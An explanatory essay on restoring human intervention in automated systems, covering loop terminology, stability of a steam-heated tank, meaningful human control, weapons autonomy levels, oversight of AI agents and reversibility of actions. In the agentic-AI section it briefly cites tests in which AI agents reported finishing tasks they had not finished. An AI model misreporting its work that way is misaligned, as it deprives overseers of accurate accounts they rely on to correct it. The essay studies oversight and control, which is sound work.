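# Restoring human intervention in automated systems: meaningful human control, reversibility and stability

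## What does it mean to restore human intervention?

Restoring human intervention in an automated system means giving people back the practical ability to approve what the system does, stop it, overrule it, take over from it or undo its work. The problem arises wherever people may want to influence a task again after machines or software have taken it on, as in chemical plants, aircraft, cars and weapons. Several disciplines study parts of it. Control engineers ask whether a process stays stable when a person takes the controls, computer scientists work out how a program can return to an earlier state, and psychologists measure how quickly people can resume a task. Philosophers and lawyers ask what makes a person's control more than nominal. The difficulty they all face is that a system may come to depend on its automation, and an intervention meant as a safeguard can then make the system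 work worse or destabilize it.

### Automated systems

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines an automated system as one that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention". Such a system can run by itself in ordinary circumstances and still need people in others. ISO/IEC reserve the word "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended field of use without outside control, although writers on weapons use it more loosely. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a human formerly carried out.

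That history explains the word "restore", but it does not fit every case. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, mention the control of fuel injector pumps, which work too quickly for human oversight. Nobody could time each injection by hand, so any human intervention there would be new. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, point out that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Even where people once did a task, an operator who gets it back may therefore find that the job has changed.

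A tank that uses steam to heat liquid flowing through it is a simple example of an automated system. In CSJMU's *Introduction to Control System* (2022), a set of university lecture slides, the controller's task is to keep the liquid at a chosen temperature, the set point, although the flow and temperature of the incoming liquid vary. The controller subtracts the measured temperature T from the set point Ts to get the deviation, ε = Ts − T. It opens the steam valve when ε is positive, because the tank is too cold, and closes it when ε is negative, because the tank is too hot. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities, divides this kind of work into measurement, comparison, computation and correction. Engineers call the system a closed loop because each correction changes the next temperature measurement.

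Under manual control, a person closes the control loop. As Murrill describes in *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory*, the set point is then in the operator's mind, and the operator makes all the control decisions. Automation usually leaves people at least one choice, since someone still has to choose the set point, such as a temperature.

### In, on and out of the loop

Policy writers have borrowed the word "loop" for any cycle of decisions, and they use it to describe a person's place in an automated process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons, has three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself while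 an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop acts without any human input. On the tank, an operator in the loop would confirm each valve movement before it happened, an operator on the loop would watch the controller and step in when necessary, and an operator out of the loop would be absent or unable to step in.

These labels depend on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from obstructions ahead. If the loop includes steering the car and deciding when to switch the cruise control on and off, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only managing speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about a production line whose output a human inspector checks. One can draw it as an automated line with a separate overseer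 or as a single system with a human inside it. Likewise, an operator who sets the tank's temperature every morning is in the loop that decides how hot the liquid should be but outside the loop that moves the valve.

The labels also do not measure how much a person can do. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to be effective. Its report cites C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The military analyst Peter Singer, quoted in the report, says the operator has half a second to veto a decision and that few operators want to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations include a person only to meet a formal requirement, in a system that was not designed to respect that person's judgment.

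Some specialists would drop the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, though they disagree about what should replace them. DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard for targeting. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, prefers "human judgment" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and reports that the US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" on the ground that it implies closer supervision than many existing weapons receive. The philosophical account of meaningful human control has two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires a link from the system's behaviour back to a person who understands it. The loop terms remain useful as a rough description of a person's position, but what that person can accomplish depends on the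 actions available to them.

### The kinds of intervention

Five acts count as human intervention.

- Approving: the system proposes an action and waits for a person's consent. The tank's controller would display "open the valve by a tenth" and do nothing until the operator agreed.
- Stopping: a person ends or suspends the system's operation. Switching off the tank's controller does not by itself stop the process, since liquid keeps flowing in and the valve may still be open.
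- Overruling: a person substitutes a different decision for one of the system's decisions, and the system carries on with the rest.
- Taking over: control passes to a person while the process keeps running, and the person makes the decisions that follow.
- Undoing: a person reverses or offsets something that the system has already done.

Approval comes before an action, stopping, overruling and taking over happen during operation, and undoing comes afterwards. Manheim and Homewood make a related distinction between control, which works before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which works afterwards or at the level of policy and mostly detects and remedies them. If people can only review past decisions, they depend on the damage being repairable, but requiring them to approve every decision can make them the slowest part of the system.

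An operator can take over from an automated system without overruling it. In *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), ISO/IEC defines a transfer of control as a handover of "control points", the switches or functions through which someone can act on a system, and notes that a transfer does not entail using them. An operator who holds the tank's valve for an hour without moving it has still taken over, because during that hour only the operator can respond to a cold inflow.

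Some systems are designed to switch between these arrangements. The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, is normally under direct human control, according to Horowitz. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster. Similarly, under the FAA standard, users should be able to override the automation unless they don't have enough time to make a decision. This exception covers many of the cases in which people would most like to intervene.

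### An action, the holding of control, and dependence

People who speak of "reversing" automation may mean reversing an action the system took, the arrangement under which it holds control, or an organisation's dependence on it. The tank can illustrate all three, which call for quite different remedies.

Suppose a faulty sensor reads too low and the controller opens the steam valve too far. The operator notices and returns the valve to its earlier position within moments, but the steam has already heated the liquid, and the tank cools only as colder liquid flows in. If the heat has spoiled the product, no valve position will restore it. ISO/IEC note that a system may return to its original state while some changes to its surroundings, or to the objects it works on, remain. They single out material processing and manufacturing as fields where designers should consider this carefully.

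Suppose the operator takes control of the valve from the controller. The operator now makes the next decision, but nothing the controller has already done needs to change. An industrial control station typically has a switch between automatic and manual control, which takes a second to turn. The operator must also know the temperature, the valve's position and how conditions are changing, and the switch doesn't provide that information. Control can also be transferred back, and an operator who has dealt with a fault will often want to do so.

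The third case is a plant that has run its tanks automatically for years and decides to return to manual shifts. The manual switch is still on the wall, but the operators who could hold a temperature by hand may have retired, the written procedures may describe equipment the plant has since replaced, and the night shift may be one person watching forty tanks. The plant has to hire, train and reorganise before the switch is of any use, which can take months. It lacks fallback capacity, meaning the trained people, tools and procedures needed to run a process without its automation. The Department of Energy handbook requires operators to be able to take over manually if a control system fails, and the FAA standard forbids relying on automation so heavily that people can no longer recover from emergencies or operate the system by hand. Both requirements depend on someone having maintained this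 capacity.

Achieving one of the three does not guarantee the others. A plant's operators may reverse individual valve movements every day but be unable to run the plant without its automatic controllers. Another plant may have operators who can run it well by hand but cannot save a batch that has already overheated.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control always depends on who is in control and at what level. By this definition, the manager of an automated plant is in control of production if she can decide what to produce and get it produced, even if nobody on the floor could hold the temperature by hand. An operator who takes over a valve from the automated system is not in control of the tank if he cannot keep its temperature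 near the set point.

### Performance and stability

Performance is how well a system does what people want from it. ISO/IEC define it as a "measurable result", without specifying what to measure. For the tank, it could be how close the temperature stays to the set point, the share of usable product or the amount of steam consumed. A change may improve one of these while worsening another.

Stability is the tendency of a system to return to its normal range after a disturbance. If a rush of cold liquid enters the tank, the temperature drops and the valve opens. The temperature may then swing above and below the set point for a while, but in a stable system these swings die away. The Department of Energy handbook also describes swings that stay the same size and swings that grow until the valve reaches the end of its travel and the process goes out of control. Delay is a common cause of such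 swings. An operator who sees no immediate effect from opening the valve may open it further, adding a second dose of heat before the first has registered.

ISO/IEC call a state stable when its measurable characteristics stay constant within a tolerance, and they treat safety separately. A stable system is not necessarily safe or good; for example, a tank can stay at a constant temperature that ruins its contents.

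The claim that people can intervene "without degrading" a system therefore combines several claims, and each needs its own test. When an operator takes control of the tank at a given moment, ε denotes the deviation from then on.

1. The disturbance at the changeover stays within limits. The largest deviation, in either direction, remains below what the product and the equipment can bear.
2. The system settles again. After some time ε enters a narrow band around its normal value and stays there.
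3. Later performance stays acceptable. Over the following hours or weeks the tank yields enough usable product at a tolerable cost in steam and labour.

How smoothly an operator takes over does not determine whether the process is stable afterwards. An operator might take over the valve without disturbing the process, then react late to each change in the inflow and produce swings that grow for an hour. In another plant, the valve might jump at the moment of transfer and overheat the batch, though the temperature returns to normal ten minutes later. A process can also settle at the wrong value. A proportional controller, which moves the valve in proportion to the deviation, can bring a process to rest with a constant deviation, called offset. A human operator can do the same, and whether that matters depends on the product.

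### Compared with what?

None of these tests can be used to judge an intervention until someone has chosen what to compare it with. If the tank's controller works well, the natural comparison is with leaving it alone, and an operator who holds the temperature a little less closely has made the plant perform worse. The comparison changes when the sensor is faulty, because the controller would go on opening the valve in response to a false reading, and even clumsy manual control might save the batch. The fair comparison is with what would have happened from the same moment onwards without the intervention. Unfortunately, the operator has to decide before anyone can know that, often relying on the instrument that has failed.

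Manual operation as it was before automation is sometimes a misleading model for restoring human intervention. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Exothermic Tank Reactor* (2006) uses a tank in which the chemical reaction gives off heat to show how automatic control can stabilise an inherently unstable process. Switching off the controller of such a tank removes what kept it steady, and a person can replace the controller only if they can do the same work in time. The plant may also have changed since its manual days, with larger tanks or narrower tolerances than any operator ever had to manage. The FAA standard advises designers to start from the explicit goals of the system rather than from a comparison of automated and manual operation, and this advice seems equally sound for people who want to restore manual operation.

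Finally, people may accept a loss of performance for the sake of control. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of the North American air defence command, told a US Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to act at "the speed of relevance" (quoted by DiNapoli). For nuclear weapons, however, the US government's 2022 policy review kept a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Horowitz otherwise wants to abandon the phrase, but thinks it arguably makes sense there because of the weapons' unique destructive power. A plant manager makes a similar choice on a smaller scale by having operators run the tank by hand for one shift a month. The temperature may vary more on that shift, but the plant keeps people who know how to control it.

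## When is human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, began circulating it in 2013 in reports urging states to require such control over individual attacks under international law. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) identify two premises behind the proposal: letting machines apply force without any human control is ethically and legally problematic, and some forms of human control are too limited to solve the problem. They cite Roff and Moyes's 2016 example of a person "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer" without understanding the situation.

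States became receptive to the phrase "meaningful human control" more quickly than to a ban because it allowed some autonomous functions and did not require diplomats to define autonomy. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, also credit its "constructive ambiguity" with helping parties with different positions talk to each other. By 2014, it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on conventional weapons, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025).

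Ambiguity is less useful to weapon designers, so Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how people control the weapons already in use. On Just Security, a website about law and national security, they listed the worries behind the demand for meaningful human control: that nobody would be accountable, that people would off-load moral responsibility for killing, and that weapons would run out of control on the battlefield. Their own account has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and design, testing and training ensure that they can control the weapon effectively. A month later their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), told the UN talks that such points help to explain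 how people control existing weapons, but took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

### Guidance control

These components are sensible, but they do not explain what makes control meaningful, and they offer little guidance on cars or chemical plants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will. Philosophers have long asked how people can be responsible for their actions if genes, upbringing and circumstances cause those actions. Compatibilists answer that people can still be responsible if they have the right kind of control.

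Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt a compatibilist account, the theory of guidance control that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory sets two conditions on the "mechanism" that leads a person to act, such as ordinary deliberation.

- The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. Given strong reasons to act or to refrain, it recognises them and produces the corresponding behaviour in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
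- The mechanism must be the agent's own. The agent has taken responsibility for it, which means seeing that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and believing both on the basis of evidence.

An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to rescue someone fails the condition of responsiveness, because he sees the reason to help but his phobia stops him from acting on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but through a mechanism that is not her own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, however, is still responsible for the result because he chose that method.

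The theory asks how the mechanism that actually operated would have behaved if the reasons had been different. It does not require that the agent could have brought about those different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen the mechanism to include machines. If people act through an automated system, one can ask whether the whole arrangement of operators, interfaces and software responds to reasons, and whether anyone has taken responsibility for it.

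### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition is their version of responsiveness to reasons. A system satisfies it if it is demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the outcome. They take the word from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would vary with the facts. Suppose that a commander uses a method M to find out whether P is true, where P stands for "children are present at the target". M tracks P if:

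1. were P false, M would not indicate that P; and
2. were P true, M would indicate that P.

A system under meaningful human control must track both the facts and people's moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if either changed in a way that mattered. Good results so far do not show that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Since many systems work with probabilities, people also have to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

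Tracing corresponds to ownership of the mechanism. The condition is that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system

- understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and the possible effects of its use; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward that person because of those effects and the person's role.

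The same person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Together they have the necessary understanding, but no one person has all of it. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm the weapon causes.

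For a self-driving car, the relevant reasons include society's traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's eccentric reading of them. The car tracks these reasons if it would brake even for a pedestrian unlike those in its training data. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale from proximal ones, such as the intention to turn right, to distal ones, such as the plan to get home safely. A car may make each turn well and still defeat that plan by taking a fast, dangerous route. Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the road. A car that handles cyclists badly may remain under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

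Tracing might lead to the car's driver, but only if she knows what the car can and cannot do and realises that she will have to answer for what it does. If she also has to supervise the car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence that drivers are able and motivated to do this in practice. Otherwise tracing must lead to someone else, such as an engineer or a manager who approved the car for sale.

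Meaningful control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is clearly culpable for that reason.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons a system should follow. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires on which someone acts, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several writers on automated driving had equated reasons with drivers' intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp replies that theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's deny control to a drug addict who acts on a desire, because the addict cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If meaningful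 human control gets its plausibility from these theories, it must concern normative reasons too.

A human override can weaken tracking. If a driver takes the wheel and accelerates because she mistakenly believes the road is clear, the car follows her intentions more closely but her normative reasons less closely.

Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, so a fact that gives the driver a reason to prevent a crash gives the manufacturer the same reason. If so, we cannot work out whether the driver or the manufacturer is responsible from the fact that the car follows those reasons. One could reject such theories, or return to motivating reasons and give up the support of the older accounts of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone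 assign responsibility, which seems to require giving up the least. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds a different problem for both tracking and tracing, which is that the relevant reasons sometimes do not settle what to do.

### From conditions to design

Engineers need a more specific target than "responsiveness to moral reasons" to design for it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties for systems in which people and AI work together.

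1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate. Carmakers already specify the conditions in which a car can drive itself, and this property adds the question of where it should. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations. In a fatal crash in 2016, a car in autonomous mode took a white truck for a piece of sky. A driver who assumes that the car has seen the truck has no reason to brake.
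3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system. A driver who gets a warning too late to act on it should not carry all the blame.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed this list through structured brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated it with scenarios about cars and hiring. Designers can use the list to see what to look for, but it gives no threshold at which control becomes meaningful.

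*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) presents a three-level framework for identifying which people can influence a system and from what distance. The level closest to the operation contains the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The next contains designers, manufacturers, those who train users, and the surroundings in which the system works. The most distant contains regulators, government and society. To apply the framework, an analyst identifies the subsystems, maps the close and distant influences on them, and works out how the system will meet the tracing and tracking conditions.

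Calvert also includes slow forms of intervention. In "distal updating", designers or regulators deliberately change the system or the user's role after evaluating how the system performs. In "proximal updating", users and learning machines improve through experience. Calvert also adds redundancy, or built-in safeguards, which earlier theory left out. The framework is better for identifying who could exercise control than for showing that a system follows their reasons, because Calvert leaves those reasons to be defined and validated for each application.

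### What weapons require

Amoroso and Tamburrini approach the matter from the purposes that control serves in war. Human control should be a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive collateral damage. It should secure the legal conditions for holding someone accountable. It should also ensure that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

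- L1: a person selects the targets and initiates any attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects targets and a person must approve before the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
- L5: a program selects and attacks targets without human involvement after activation.

L1 and L2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules, where the "if" part describes the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how it works. L3 might be enough for an attack on a military target that commanders have already chosen and mapped, and L4 for the naval gun Phalanx when it defends a ship against incoming missiles. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning or loitering in search of targets, are reasons for stricter control. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider L5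 incompatible with meaningful human control in all cases.

The power to intervene is central to their scale, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define meaningful control without mentioning it. Whether an override is enough for meaningful control is a separate question from whether it is necessary.

### Is an override button sufficient?

The case for sufficiency runs as follows.

1. An operator with a working override can prevent any action that the system is about to take.
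2. Someone who can prevent an action has control over it.
3. Control of this kind makes the system answer to human reasons and makes the operator fairly responsible.

Therefore a working override is sufficient for meaningful human control.

The first premise is false of many fast systems, as the half-second veto on the C-RAM gun shows, but suppose the operator has plenty of time. The second is true if "control" means causal influence. The third is the problem. Suppose the operator presses the stop button by reflex whenever a red light comes on. She would press it if a loose wire lit the light, but not if children walked into danger and the light stayed off. Her behaviour tracks the light, so she makes the system no more responsive than the light already did. Nor can the outcome be traced to her if she has no idea what the light means.

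Operators can lack meaningful control even when they are not acting by reflex. In the hiring scenario of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, software scores video interviews and lists candidates for the next round without explaining the scores. Even if the employer can overrule the list, nothing in it helps the employer judge when to do so. Veluwenkamp makes the same point about people who have the power to stop a procedure but not enough information to know when they should.

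The operator's reflex may be a good one. The engineers may have chosen the lamp's trigger with care, understood the dangers and accepted responsibility, and in an emergency a trained reflex may work better than deliberation. The system might well be under meaningful control then, but the control would come from the engineers' understanding rather than the operator's button, because a relay connecting the lamp to the brake would do her job equally well. It is much more plausible that she has meaningful control if she also has information, time and training, but that is no longer a claim about an override alone.

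### Is the power to intervene necessary?

Someone who thinks that it is could argue this way.

1. Meaningful control requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for as long as it acts.
2. Those reasons may change after launch.
3. The system will respond to such changes only if a person can intervene.

Therefore meaningful control requires that a person be able to intervene.

Suppose a warship fires an interceptor at an incoming missile over empty sea. The interceptor has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. Its designers made it dive into the water if the target turns out to be an airliner, and it does so reliably in tests. The officer who fires it knows its limits and accepts that she will have to answer for the result. The first two premises may be true here, but the third is false, because the interceptor would respond to an airliner without her help. Guidance control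 supports the same conclusion, since it depends on how the actual mechanism would respond to different reasons.

Roorda argues that commanders can keep sufficient control over an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch, while Asaro insists on a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that someone can be in control without being close to the action in time or space, but doubt that existing procedures guarantee control. Current weapons cannot reliably tell a civilian from a combatant, and a commander may be unable to assess everything a responsible launch requires, from the weapon's software security to the training of its operators.

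The best defence of necessity is that the interceptor succeeds only because its designers foresaw what might change. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to weapons that loiter for long periods, during which the conditions that justified the launch may disappear. They add that machine-learning systems make unexpected mistakes that a human operator would easily notice. A person with a veto offers some protection against failures that nobody foresaw. Their requirement that a moral agent make the decision to kill goes further, because it excludes even a perfectly reliable machine if that machine is not a moral agent.

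That last argument has little force when the target is an unmanned missile, and Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that some defensive systems may have to respond faster than people can follow. The claim that meaningful control always requires the power to intervene therefore seems too strong, though the interceptor example does not refute it outright. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions but do not claim that they are jointly sufficient, so an opponent could accept both and add the power to intervene as a third. They also require a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable. This is harder to demonstrate the longer the system runs and the less predictable its surroundings are, which strengthens the case for keeping a way to stop it.

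### Can the person still step in?

An override protects against unforeseen failures only if someone is fit to use it. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) criticize existing frameworks of meaningful human control for treating people's capacity for control as stable and always available. They distinguish a person's present readiness to think and decide, which can recover when information arrives more slowly, from the underlying competence, which weakens over weeks to years without practice and is not restored when readiness recovers. On their model, responsibility should pass to the person only when the person has demonstrably regained the capacity to decide. Until then, developers and deployers share it.

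The objection is only partly fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who ask for evidence that drivers can do their part and for training where they cannot. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise tie responsibility to ability. But someone who satisfies the tracing condition when a system enters service may no longer satisfy it two years later, and the definition doesn't specify how often to check. Margondai and colleagues offer a theory and describe the evidence for loss of skill as "convergent rather than conclusive". Experiments on drivers and doctors are relevant to how serious the problem is in practice.

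### Extending the conditions to AI agents

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, raise a further difficulty for intervention. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of delegating if she approved each reply, but if she reviewed only general patterns, she might discover a harm after it had occurred. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings. Each refusal has a good reason and would not have prompted her to step in, but most of the people turned away are students who need supervision.

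They propose that she set out her distal reasons beforehand in a "normative agenda". It states the purposes of the delegation, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments the agent should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The agent tracks her reasons, in the technical sense, if its behaviour would change when the agenda changed. Baum and colleagues think the agenda also answers Veluwenkamp's worry about agent-neutral reasons, because it contains the reasons she has as a supervisor of these students and a member of this institution. They accept that this answer works only where someone occupies such a role.

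If harm follows, she must explain and justify her agenda even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame. They retain intervention during operation, and the agenda specifies when to call for it. This relies heavily on the agent or a separate monitor to recognise the moment. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, and they conclude that people should postpone high-risk deployments if they cannot adequately express, inspect and revise the agenda.

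Inspection also comes too late for some mistakes. At the end of the week, the group leader can add a rule that protects supervision meetings, and the agent may follow it from then on. But if the agent has already forwarded an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, the group leader cannot retrieve the copies by changing the agenda.

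## What can be undone after an automated system has acted?

If the research-group leader's agent had deleted a draft from her own computer instead of forwarding the manuscript, she could probably have recovered it, as long as a backup existed and she noticed the loss before the backup expired. The same software may make either mistake just as easily, but the mistakes differ in whether they can be undone, how long that takes and whether she has the authority to do it.

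### The chance of getting back

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns by trial and error, have turned this into a number. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s as the highest probability, over every course of action π that could follow, of coming back to s within K steps:

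φ(s, a, K) = sup over π of P(the system is in s again within K steps | state s, action a, then π)

Here "sup" (supremum) is the highest value, or the ceiling that the values approach. When time is unlimited, they call an action reversible if this number is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. If the number is in between, going back depends partly on chance.

Physical systems seldom return to exactly the same state, so a practical definition needs a tolerance δ and a required probability p. An action is then reversible if some available course of action brings the system within δ of s in at most K steps, with a probability of at least p. Increasing K or δ never makes a reversible action irreversible, because any course of action that met the stricter limits also meets the looser ones. Removing options can make a reversible action irreversible, but never the reverse, so an action may be irreversible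 for someone who lacks a password and reversible for someone who has it.

Suppose the steam-heated tank should be at 60 °C but its faulty sensor has let it reach 80 °C. Liquid flows in at 20 °C, and the tank holds ten minutes' worth of inflow. If the operator returns the steam valve to its normal setting, the temperature t minutes later is 60 + 20e^(−t/10). It comes within 5 °C of the set point after 14 minutes and within 1 °C after 30, but never reaches exactly 60 °C. If the batch must be saved within 20 minutes, the mistake is reversible for a product that tolerates an error of 5 °C but not for one that tolerates only 1 °C. The operator can cool the tank faster by shutting off the steam completely. The temperature is then 20 + 60e^(−t/10), which passes 60 °C after about four minutes. If only a supervisor may shut off the steam, the operator must first reach the supervisor by phone.

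The formula counts the tank as restored as soon as it reaches 60 °C, even if it keeps cooling, so the operator of a continuous process must also reopen the valve in time and hold the temperature there. The value of φ also depends on what the state s includes. For a spoiled batch, φ is zero if s includes product quality.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate the probability of return by counting. After each action, their software records 1 if the earlier state recurs within K steps and 0 otherwise, and averages these scores as it runs. A longer K lets more actions count as reversible. The average depends on how the software currently behaves, so an action can score low merely because the software never tried to go back. The software also undoes moves that turn out badly, which cut falls in a simulated cliff-walking task by more than 99.8%. It does this by returning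 the simulated walker to its previous position, which cannot be done at a real cliff.

### What it costs to go back

People often lack the data to estimate a probability. Planning researchers do without one by distinguishing actions that might be undone from those that can always be undone. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds the cost of undoing them. In its example of a shopping agent, every step costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Undoing the step of adding an item to the cart always costs 1, because the agent either removes the item or, if it became unavailable before reaching the cart, searches again.

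An order is harder to undo. If the item has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches again and puts the item back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the total is 12. These are best-case totals, because the item may become unavailable while the agent is putting it back, and each failure means another search. The agent will eventually get back to a full cart if repeated attempts do not fail forever, but the worst-case total has no upper limit.

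Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action unless the cost of undoing it has an acceptable upper limit. Such limits are hard to establish. Their software could guarantee that 383 of the 1,871 actions in a standard set of planning problems were reversible at a limited cost. For another 506, including 504 from a single problem domain, it could guarantee reversal but found no limit on the cost. It certified 158 as irreversible and could not classify 813. The software searches only some of the possible ways to undo an action, so it may have missed low-cost ones.

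### Logs, checkpoints and sagas

Inside a computer, recovery relies mostly on records made beforehand. A database saves the old and new values of each change in a log before it makes the change permanent. It also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the whole state.

Suppose that a plant's stock database saves a checkpoint at 9:00, showing 100 drums of solvent. At 9:05 a clerk issues 20 drums, and the database commits the transaction, which makes it final. At 9:10 the purchasing software starts to reserve another 30 drums, but the power fails before it finishes. When the power returns, the database

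1. loads the checkpoint, which gives 100 drums;
2. repeats the logged changes in order, giving 80 and then 50; and
3. finds no commit entry for the reservation and writes back the old value, 80.

The clerk's work survives and the half-finished reservation disappears. If an engineer later learns that a committed entry was wrong, they can use the same records to rebuild the state from just before it. Doing so also removes everything that people committed afterwards, unless someone puts it back.

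This method suits transactions that last a fraction of a second, but a job that takes hours would keep other users from the data it needs. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, so that other users' work can run between them. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

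Suppose the purchasing software has to set aside €5,000, order 50 drums from a supplier and book a lorry. The compensating steps are to release the money, cancel the order and cancel the lorry. If no lorry is available, the software works backwards, cancelling the order and then releasing the money.

Compensation can leave some effects of the original action in place. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee. Another manager may have postponed a repair because the €5,000 was unavailable, and releasing the money does not bring the repair forward. A saga allows such leftover effects so that other people can keep working in the meantime. It also requires someone to have written a compensating step for each ordinary one, and the compensating step may itself fail.

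### Effects outside the system

A rollback can restore only the plant's own stored data. If the plant restores its database to the 9:00 checkpoint, it loses its record of a 9:30 purchase order for drums, but the supplier still has the order and may already be loading them. The plant can ask the supplier to cancel, but that is a new action, and the supplier may refuse. Because the plant no longer has a record of the order, its software may also order the drums again.

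AI agents are prone to this kind of duplication. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, describes how it can happen after an agent is restored from a checkpoint. The agent writes its requests again in slightly different form, so outside services treat them as new. It may then pay a bill twice or act on a permission that it had already used up. The survey reports a remedy, which is to keep a separate record of irreversible effects and, after a restore, reuse the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

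Engineers can also hold output back until they are sure of it, though this causes delay and, if people do the checking, a queue. Once the output is released, other systems may act on it, and undoing the original action may then mean rolling those systems back too.

### Five classes of reversibility

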